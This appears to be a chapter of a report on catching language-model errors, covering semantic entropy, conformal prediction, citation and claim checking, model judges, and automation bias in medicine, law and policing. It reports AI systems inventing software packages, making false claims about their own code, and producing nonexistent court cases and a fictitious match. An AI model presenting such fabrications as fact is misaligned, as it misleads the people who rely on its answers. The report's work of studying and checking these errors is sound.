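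When the prompt invited the models to admit uncertainty, the share of errors that were both confident and persistent fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed about half of the remaining errors of this kind, although their results varied widely. Signals from internal states worked best on persistent errors, and stated confidence worked worst because a confidently worded answer contains no sign of doubt.

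Semantic entropy still seems a reasonable filter for short factual questions, but none of these results justifies using it to approve medical advice without first testing it on the hospital's own cases.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that appears in all of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they designed semantic entropy only for errors that vary at random. They call those errors confabulations, but Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist.

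To measure how much this matters, Tan and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same wrong meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then tested several kinds of detector on four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUCs.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
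| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does so poorly here partly by definition, because the researchers selected errors in which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. An AUC below 0.5 means that the wrong answers usually had lower entropy than the right ones, some of which did vary. The fall in the other rows is more informative, because the definition didn't require it. Even the probes, which did best, were worse at detecting repeated errors.

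Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If that trend holds for today's leading models, which are probably much larger than any in the study, checks based on agreement will miss a growing share of their errors. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but did not establish the cause.

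Different models seldom make the same error. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe of a second model's hidden states raised the AUC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the researchers tested on the other question set. These results support checks that use evidence from outside the model.

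### From a score to a rule

The simplest rule gives an answer if its doubt score is at or below a cut-off and withholds it otherwise. The cut-off determines the coverage and the error rate, which here is the share of given answers that are wrong.

Lowering the cut-off reduces coverage and, if the score predicts errors, also reduces the error rate. Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions, and the software measures the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers to each. The last two columns use Kalai and colleagues' scoring, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

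| Highest entropy allowed | Answers given (coverage) | Wrong answers | Error rate | Score, penalty of 3 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 (100%) | 300 | 30% | −200 | −2,000 |
| 0.8 | 800 (80%) | 160 | 20% | 160 | −800 |
| 0.4 (at least nine agree) | 600 (60%) | 72 | 12% | 312 | −120 |
| 0 (all ten agree) | 400 (40%) | 32 | 8% | 272 | 80 |

With a penalty of 3, the best of these cut-offs is 0.4. With a penalty of 9, the software should answer only when all ten samples agree. At the invented hospital's penalty of 19, even that rule scores −240, so the hospital would do better to withhold every answer. The model repeats the 32 remaining errors in all ten samples, which gives them the same agreement score as the remaining right answers, so no cut-off can remove them without withholding every answer.

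The software should apply the threshold for withholding an answer, because models do not reliably follow one given in the prompt. Wu and colleagues first trained their model to abstain according to a threshold stated in each question, but its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. Having the model state a probability and then comparing that with the threshold worked better.

### Split conformal prediction

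A cut-off that gave an 8% error rate on past questions may do worse on new ones, partly because somebody chose it for its low error rate on the old ones. Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, sets a cut-off from past cases with a guarantee.

Suppose a version of the invented tool assigns a probability to every possible diagnosis. The hospital wants a shortlist that leaves out the right diagnosis for at most 10% of patients.

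1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are now certain and who played no part in training the tool. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the tool did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error allowance of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.
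4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The right diagnosis is on the list if the score is in one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90% (or more, if scores can tie). This is true even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor tool will need longer lists. The tool can offer a diagnosis as an answer if it is the only one on the list, while a list with several is a reason to hand the case to a doctor.

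The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the old ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information about their scores. A flu epidemic, a new blood test or an update to the model could break this condition.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all patients and may not hold for a particular patient or group. If 80 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, a tool allowed to miss the right diagnosis for 10% of patients could leave it off the lists of all 80. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately on patients who had heart attacks. To allow misses for only 1% of them, it needs at least 99 such patients, which means records of about 1,240 patients if 8% have heart attacks.

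The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration cases. A hospital that happens to draw 99 unusually easy cases will set its cut-off too low. With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, the true share of lists containing the right diagnosis will usually be somewhere between 83% and 95%. More calibration cases would narrow that range. (Papers on conformal prediction call this share "coverage", which is different from the share of questions a system answers.)

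### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the entire answer. The software splits each past answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, perhaps based on its agreement with other sampled answers. Reviewers then mark which claims are false. Each answer's score is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims, or zero if it has none.

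With 99 past answers and a 10% allowance, the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score. In a new answer, the software deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the cut-off. If the new answers resemble the old ones, on average at least 90% of the new answers will contain no false claims after these deletions.

This can remove a lot of useful text. Suppose an answer contains four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the third is false. Deleting every claim at or below a cut-off of 0.7 removes the false claim but also the true one at 0.6. A cut-off of 0.95 leaves nothing, and the empty answer still satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. Long answers are affected most, because for 20 independent claims to have a 90% chance of all being true, each must be about 99.5% likely.

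The deleted claims may also be the ones the reader needs, such as an uncertain report of pain in the left arm. And if the software deletes one step of an argument, the conclusion may no longer make sense.

For that reason, Wu and colleagues keep the whole answer and highlight the doubtful claims. Setting aside the highlighted claims modestly improved the ratio of right to wrong claims, by about 20% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Highlighting also leaves the decision to readers, who may ignore the highlights.

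### Stopping a line of reasoning early

Reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens before reaching a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) present a method for stopping such attempts partway through. They train a small probe on finished attempts, labeling every position in an attempt by whether the final answer was right. The probe learns to estimate an unfinished attempt's chance of ending in a right answer.

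The software stops an attempt when the estimated chance of success falls below r, the value of the fallback on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. For example, if passing the problem to a person is worth 0.3, the software stops any attempt whose estimated chance of success drops below 30%.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics problems with two small models. Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it finished every attempt. When the software stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

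The method greatly reduces coverage. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would answer only 100, getting 64 right and 36 wrong, instead of answering all of them and getting 160 right and 840 wrong. The method also saves computing time, though less than deciding from the question alone. It achieved 63–86% of the token savings of that approach at 10% abstention, and 92–95% at 90% abstention.

Stopping early can also waste a good attempt. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.9 and the attempt has a 60% chance of success, which the next step is equally likely to raise to 99% or lower to 21%. Stopping now is worth 0.9. Waiting for that step before deciding is worth 0.945, the average of 0.99 and 0.9, ignoring the small cost of the extra tokens. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a later check can do better when weak attempts recover. A user who needs near-certainty should probably stop only hopeless attempts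 early and make the main decision at the end.

A program can check the answers to competition problems, so it is easy to label thousands of attempts. A medical version would be much harder to train because a program cannot check diagnoses in the same way.

### When the chest-pain tool should hand over a case

Semantic entropy would be a poor guide if the invented tool only named the most likely cause of the pain. For a patient with an 8% risk of a heart attack, a good model might answer "muscular" all ten times. The entropy would be zero, yet the hospital should admit the patient. Entropy also does not depend on which answers are dangerous. Six answers of "muscular", three of "reflux" and one of "heart attack" give 0.90 nats, the same as six of "heart attack", three of "reflux" and one of "muscular".

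It would be better if the tool estimated each patient's risk of a heart attack and the hospital calibrated that estimate on 99 past patients who had one. To miss at most 10% of heart attacks, the hospital sets the cut-off at the 10th-lowest of the 99 estimates. To miss at most 1%, it uses the lowest. The tool advises "send home" only for patients below the cut-off and refers everyone else to a clinician.

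The table shows what might happen to 1,000 new patients, 80 of whom are having a heart attack, if the doctor admits everyone the tool hands over. As before, a missed heart attack counts as much as 19 needless admissions.

| Rule | Heart attacks missed, on average | Needless admissions | Total harm, in needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everyone | 0 | 920 | 920 |
| Miss at most 1% | 0.8 | 620 | 635 |
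| Miss at most 10% | 8 | 320 | 472 |

With these numbers, the 1% rule does more harm by the hospital's own weighting, even though it sounds safer. Conformal prediction can enforce an error allowance, but the hospital still has to choose that allowance by weighing the harms and counting how many patients each rule would send home. If the hospital thinks eight missed heart attacks are unacceptable, it should raise its 19-to-1 weighting.

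The tool should also hand over patients whose estimates are unstable. If ten runs give one patient risks between 1% and 9%, a single run could easily fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. The hospital could use the highest of the ten estimates as the patient's score. It must then score the 99 past patients the same way, or the guarantee won't apply.

Some patients, such as a pregnant woman or a teenager, will be unlike any of the 99, and the tool should hand them over regardless of its estimate. After each update to the model, the hospital should also suspend the "send home" advice until it has recalibrated the cut-off.

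These rules will still miss some errors that the tool repeats. If it misreads the pain's start time in all ten runs, the estimates may agree closely on a low risk.

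## Checking an answer against sources, rules and a second model

If the hypothetical chest-pain tool misreads when the pain started in all ten runs, checking any one run against the patient's record will reveal the mistake, but comparing the runs with one another will not. The record is evidence from outside the model, as are a published guideline, a fixed dose limit and, to a lesser degree, a different model's output.

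### Checking one claim at a time

A person or program that checks a long answer should begin by taking it apart.

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false. "The drug prevents one heart attack in five and is safe in pregnancy" contains two.
2. Find a source for each claim, either the one the answer cites or a better one.
3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Confirm that it is current, meaning that no later edition, ruling or retraction has replaced it.
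5. Compare the claim with the relevant passage, and decide whether the passage supports all of it, part of it or none of it.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a check on whether the source applies to the reader's situation. A trial in young athletes may support a sentence about chest pain but still be a poor guide to treating a 70-year-old with diabetes.

A machine can do some of these steps much better than others. Suppose a brief cites a case for the rule that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. To check that the case exists, a program looks up the volume and page number in a database of court opinions, such as CourtListener, and compares the names and year. If nothing matches, the citation is probably invented, though a failed search is not proof. Naboulsi reports that a language model with web search sometimes counted real works as fabricated because its searches failed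 to confirm them. A program can also check whether a case is still current if the database records which decisions have been overruled.

It is harder to check whether the opinion supports the brief's claim. The words "30 days" might appear because the tenant's lawyer argued for that limit, because a dissenting judge would have adopted it, or because they describe a rule that covers only commercial leases. A search would find the phrase each time, but only someone who followed the court's reasoning would see that the case does not help the brief.

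*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking only whether a cited source exists misses most bad citations. Fifteen models answered legal questions without search tools, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also classified 5,140 of the laws and rulings cited in the answers. It judged that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. Even a perfect check of existence would have caught only about 1 in 29 of the bad citations. A legal team looked up the citations in a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on about 91% of them. GPT-5.4 never flagged an answer whose citations the team accepted, so its mistakes were all missed errors, and the true share of bad citations may be higher.

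### How many medical claims their sources support

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, an automated version of claim-level checking. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from medical web pages, and five models answered them and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it, even if the model had cited that source for something else.

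By this generous standard, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search still had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For the other four models, which had no web access, between 30% and 60% of the links they gave did not lead to a valid page.

Those models are long out of date. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026) tested fourteen newer ones on 222 questions about preventing heart disease and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections of four American guidelines and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim. Where a quotation supported only part of a claim, the researchers searched the supplied guideline sections for the missing evidence.

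| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation | Claims fully supported after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the failures were details the quotation did not cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the sentence it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks. The last column suggests the stronger models usually had a basis for such details but quoted too little of it. A doctor who reads only the quotation can't tell such a detail from an invented one, so she still has to open the guideline.

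The researchers had written the questions so that the guidelines contained the answers, which made the conditions favourable. GPT-5-mini did best here, but when Onweller and colleagues tested 11 commercial models on open-ended web research, it produced the most citations and had the lowest share of supported claims. Buyers should therefore test whether citations support the claims on the kind of work the system will do. A supported claim can still be false if the guideline it matches is outdated.

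### Dose limits, recalculation and running code

A fixed rule can stop some dangerous advice without anyone judging its wording. Suppose a hospital's software limits adults to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and a language model recommends 1 gram every four hours. The software calculates that this is 6 grams a day and blocks the order. As long as it reads doses and intervals correctly, it will block every order above the limit. But it would still allow 4 grams for a patient with liver disease, for whom that may be too much, and it would allow the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

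Recalculation shows whether a result follows from its inputs. If the invented chest-pain tool lists items worth 1, 2 and 2 points and reports a total of 3, ordinary software will get 5 and flag the error, but it will not detect that one of the items is wrong. If the tool records six hours of pain instead of one, every later calculation can still be correct.

Tests show that a program gives the expected results for the inputs tested, but they can miss false claims about what the program does. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly available models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, such as counting the different items in an unlimited stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The models made something up in 54% of their responses. In 43% of those cases, the code would compile and run, but the comments or the explanation made false claims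 about it.

Many of the other requests named a software package that does not exist. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed, and the largest model supplied installation instructions, options and a security tip. Larger models had less of an advantage on these requests than on logically impossible tasks, as one would expect if package names are arbitrary facts. Models with at least 80 billion parameters invented details about nonexistent packages and features in 61% of responses, compared with 32% for impossible tasks.

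A program can catch an invented software package by looking up its name in the public registry. But an attacker who notices which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, and the lookup will then succeed. As with a cited court case, somebody has to check what the package is as well as whether it exists.

### What a formal proof covers

The strongest guarantee comes from a formal proof. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a precise logical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. If the checker is sound, the statement holds for every input the definitions allow, including inputs nobody thought to test.

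The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it means. Suppose the invented hospital's engineers prove that the tool never advises "send home" for a patient whose risk is above 5%. In the proof, "risk" means the number the tool calculates. If the tool calculates 3% for a patient whose true risk is 8%, it can advise "send home" without violating the theorem. The same could happen if the software stores a missing blood test result as zero.

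Someone who understands both medicine and the formal language has to check that the hospital's policy is translated correctly, including when a language model does the translation. A proof that Robodebt's software correctly divided each yearly income by 26 would have been valid, but it would not have removed any of the false debts.

### A second model as the checker

Most advice is too varied to check with rules and proofs, so developers often have a second language model check the first. If the first model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the checker misses 10% of those errors, 10 wrong answers get through, which is 1% of the total.

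This calculation holds only if the checker catches the first model's errors as often as it caught the errors used to measure its 10% miss rate. If both models learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, the checker might miss 60% of the first model's errors. It would still catch 40 errors, but 60 wrong answers, or 6% of the total, would get through, six times as many as the hospital expected.

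A vendor's accuracy figure for a checker is unverified until an independent group has tested the product on errors like the buyer's. One such test contradicted LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations. An accuracy figure can also mislead, because if 10% of answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate. A buyer learns more from the share of wrong answers the checker catches and the share of right answers it rejects.

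### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

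Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. Using a checker from a different company therefore gives only partial protection.

The 60% in this study covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss is lower. Suppose the second model answers each question itself and flags any disagreement. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match, it misses 30% of the errors. If 10% of the first model's answers are wrong, then 3% of all its answers are errors that go unflagged.

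Models may share fewer errors when they write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Tan and colleagues found that models seldom repeated one another's consistent errors, but they tested only a few models on short factual questions. Neither result shows how often models would share errors when giving medical advice.

Taking a majority vote of many models has the same weakness. On Manrique and colleagues' 305 multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly usually chose the same wrong option. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and it counted the weakest equally with the rest, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help goes a little too far. But someone who already had access to the best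 model would have lost accuracy by using the vote instead.

### How far to trust a model as a judge

Language models are fairly good at checking one claim against one passage. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of statements, higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.86 between their judge and two human annotators. Both annotators co-authored the paper but did not see the judge's labels.

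Judging a whole answer is harder. Manrique and colleagues' judge model accepted 8.8% of legal answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while their human experts accepted 41.8%. Yet the judge and the experts ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order. A law firm could reasonably use such a judge to choose a model, but using it to filter individual answers would discard about four in five of the useful ones.

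How reliably a model judges answers depends largely on the information it has. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated less accurate models by marking shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models by marking right answers wrong. Asking a judge whether an answer addresses the question does not replace checking the facts. Across 11,055 free-text answers in the Colombian study, relevance scores were almost unrelated to correctness scores.

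### What the answer leaves out

Checking only the text of a summary cannot reveal a fact it leaves out, such as the pain in a patient's left arm. In medicine, such omissions can be the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of medical consultation cases, depending on the system. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), which summarises that study, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

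Whether models more often omit decisions or get them wrong depends on the task. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), models planning a patient's initial tests omitted 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got 0.3% wrong. When determining how far the cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong.

A second model can miss facts left out of a text even when it has the source material. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of the kind that AI software writes from a recorded consultation. They made flawed copies of complete notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a model judge, given the transcript, then scored the notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their ability to score the flawed copy below the original was between 0.79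 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed facts.

Fox and colleagues suggest that "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, while rewording the question and taking votes did not help much. A single prompt that listed and checked the facts found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would find about 37 of them and raise about 56 false alarms. A more elaborate version that checked each fact separately raised fewer false alarms but found only 24.6% of the notes with omissions. The lead author works at a company, Composo, and the researchers designed the elaborate version themselves, so an independent test would be valuable.

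Listing the facts in a transcript also cannot reveal a question that the doctor forgot to ask. For that, someone has to decide what a complete answer contains before seeing any answers. For the invented chest-pain tool, the test could run as follows:

1. Clinicians list what every assessment must cover, such as when the pain began, whether it spreads, the heart tracing, the blood tests, diabetes and drug allergies. They also mark which omissions could be dangerous.
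2. For each test patient, they write down the correct entry for every item from the full record, or note that the record lacks it.
3. A person or a model takes the tool's answer and asks a closed question about each item, such as "Does it state when the pain began?"
4. The hospital reports the share of items covered, with a separate figure for the dangerous ones.

*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a similar system that turns a medical guideline into a checklist and applies it to patient records one item at a time. Medical experts confirm the choice of guideline, because the language model was poor at suggesting the right one.

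Fox and colleagues audited 98 doctors' notes from two public collections and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. This is a reason not to skip the second step and use an existing note as the standard of completeness.

Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool that searches for facts missing from AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed ten of its suggestions for each of 25 summaries. Of these suggestions, 56% were considered meaningful omissions by at least one clinician, but only 28% by both. Even so, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both considered meaningful.

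Written criteria probably reduce this disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without instructions, the kappa between the models was 0.18. It was 0.66 with a written rubric, but the models and facts were also different, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

A checklist can only test for what someone thought to include. A patient whose chest pain began after a long flight may have a blood clot in the lung. If recent travel isn't on the checklist, a summary that leaves out the flight can still pass every check.

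## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A doctor who talks to the patient might hear about a long flight that the checklist left out. Partly because people can catch such omissions, many organisations require a person to approve each AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. But experiments and court records show that reviewers often approve wrong advice and sometimes give up a correct judgment to follow it.

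### Why approval is not the same as checking

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who reviewed research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces and attributed the bias to limited attention. People who trust a system watch it less closely and attend to other work.

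Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If people read AI advice in a similar way, reviewers of a more accurate model will miss fewer errors in total, but a larger share of the errors it makes.

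Checking also uses up time the tool was meant to save. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to write a chest-pain assessment herself, one minute to read the tool's version, and eight more to compare it with the patient's record. She saves one minute per patient if she checks properly and nine if she only reads it, and on most days nothing goes wrong when she skips the check.

Responsibility can also be unclear. The doctor may assume the hospital tested the tool, while the hospital relies on the doctor to catch the tool's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flying task when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Naming a responsible person can therefore help, though it won't give that person more time to check the output.

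### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice as well as ordinary references. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

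Doctors who saw altered advice in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who saw the original advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it did not remove the problem. Half of the cases also contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. In real use, doctors would see wrong advice less often but might be less alert to it. A tool can raise doctors' average accuracy and still mislead them when it is wrong, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states.

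The clearest evidence on reviewers' experience comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
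|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced group scored more than twice as high as the least experienced. Even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of those X-rays. A hospital that has junior staff review AI output because their time is cheaper may be choosing the people least able to catch the AI's errors.

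Two studies from 2026 found less frequent harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a model's predictions. Of the 5,264 predictions displayed, 120 were wrong. Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 observations, 12 of which met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. They did better with AI more often than they did worse.

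Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the 120 wrong predictions. The second figure is more relevant because a reviewer can adopt an error only when there is one. Even so, it doesn't measure how often pathologists accepted a wrong prediction, because someone who would have made the same mistake without AI loses no accuracy by accepting it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and the study recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the expert switched from an initial estimate to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The study puts the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include those where the AI's advice was right.

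Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The study had too little usable data for its planned statistical tests, so the finding is tentative. It suggests that counting mistakes isn't enough to judge the effect of a heavy workload.

### Invented cases in court

Court judgments sometimes record who checked a document and what each person missed. In the High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister had written the grounds for a homeless man's claim for temporary housing and cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real dispute over a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the law requires councils to provide housing while they review a decision, but the Act says only that they "may".

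The law centre that had hired her did not check citations supplied by barristers. Its chief executive said it had not occurred to him or his paralegal that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor discovered the problem when he tried to find the cases. When he complained, the law centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that called the errors "cosmetic". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre each to pay the council £2,000.

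Nobody has established that AI produced these citations. The barrister denied using AI tools for the research, though she later said she might have taken account of AI summaries in ordinary search results without realising what they were. The High Court considered that either she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would amount to contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start proceedings.

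The AI origin is clearer in a second case that the court decided in the same judgment. The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports that a lawyer in a £90 million lawsuit cited 18 cases that did not exist. The client said that publicly available AI tools had produced the false information, and the lawyer had relied on the client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research.

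A year later, the High Court's *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026) described a similar failure by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In June 2025, the CPS filed a document in an extradition appeal that cited two nonexistent cases. Nine days later, a barrister working for the same side cited them again in another document. The court did not notice the false citations when it gave permission for the appeal that September.

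The false citations came to light in early 2026, when that barrister and the opposing lawyers each tried to find the cases and could not. Anyone who had searched for them in June could have found the same. The CPS said that AI was the likely source but that the critical failing was human, because the lawyer reviewing the document had not checked it properly. Managers then examined 78 of the lawyer's other cases. They found no similar problems and judged the work to be of a good standard, so the lawyer was apparently not always careless.

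UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, relaying a Guardian report from November 2026, describes a second CPS case. A senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent ruling while defending the decision to prosecute a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. She said she had meant a real ruling from 15 years earlier, but two judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. They found that the false citation had not affected the outcome.

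The ruling probably came from an AI-generated summary in internet search results, though nobody has confirmed this. The CPS already required people to review AI output, but staff can easily break such a rule by accident if they do not recognise a search summary as AI output.

UA.News also reports that a register of such UK cases, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, has reached 101 entries, including confirmed, likely and disputed AI errors. *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, an earlier article by Lee, counted 38 UK decisions, 21 involving people representing themselves and 10 involving lawyers. Lee may have used different rules for the two counts, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. Both are probably too low, because many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

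The counts may also overrepresent errors that are easy to find. Lee distinguishes eight types of error, from a wholly invented case to a real case with a distorted ruling. A lawyer or a program can expose an invented case by searching for it, but a search won't expose a distorted ruling. In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for errors, whereas a patient or a benefit claimant usually has no one in that role.

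### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made a similar mistake in 2025. The force gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a report on the risks of letting supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match at Aston Villa. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never happened. The group advised against admitting the visiting supporters, and they did not attend.

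The chief constable at first told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the false match had come from a Google search. In January 2026, he corrected this in a letter to the committee, saying it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The error may not have changed the decision, since the report gave other reasons for concern.

The Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who examined the episode for the Home Secretary, found that confirmation bias had influenced how the force assessed and presented its intelligence. This bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already believes, makes reviewers least likely to question errors that fit the conclusion they expect, even when checking would take only a few minutes, as looking up West Ham's past fixtures would have.

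### Military decision support

Military decision-support systems combine intelligence from many sources and may suggest targets or rank plans. Most public evidence about them consists of policy analysis and company claims. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that much of the technology is secret and that journalists often repeat vendors' marketing without scrutiny. For example, Clearview AI says it has collected 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media and has offered its face-recognition system to Ukraine, but the system's overall reliability is unclear.

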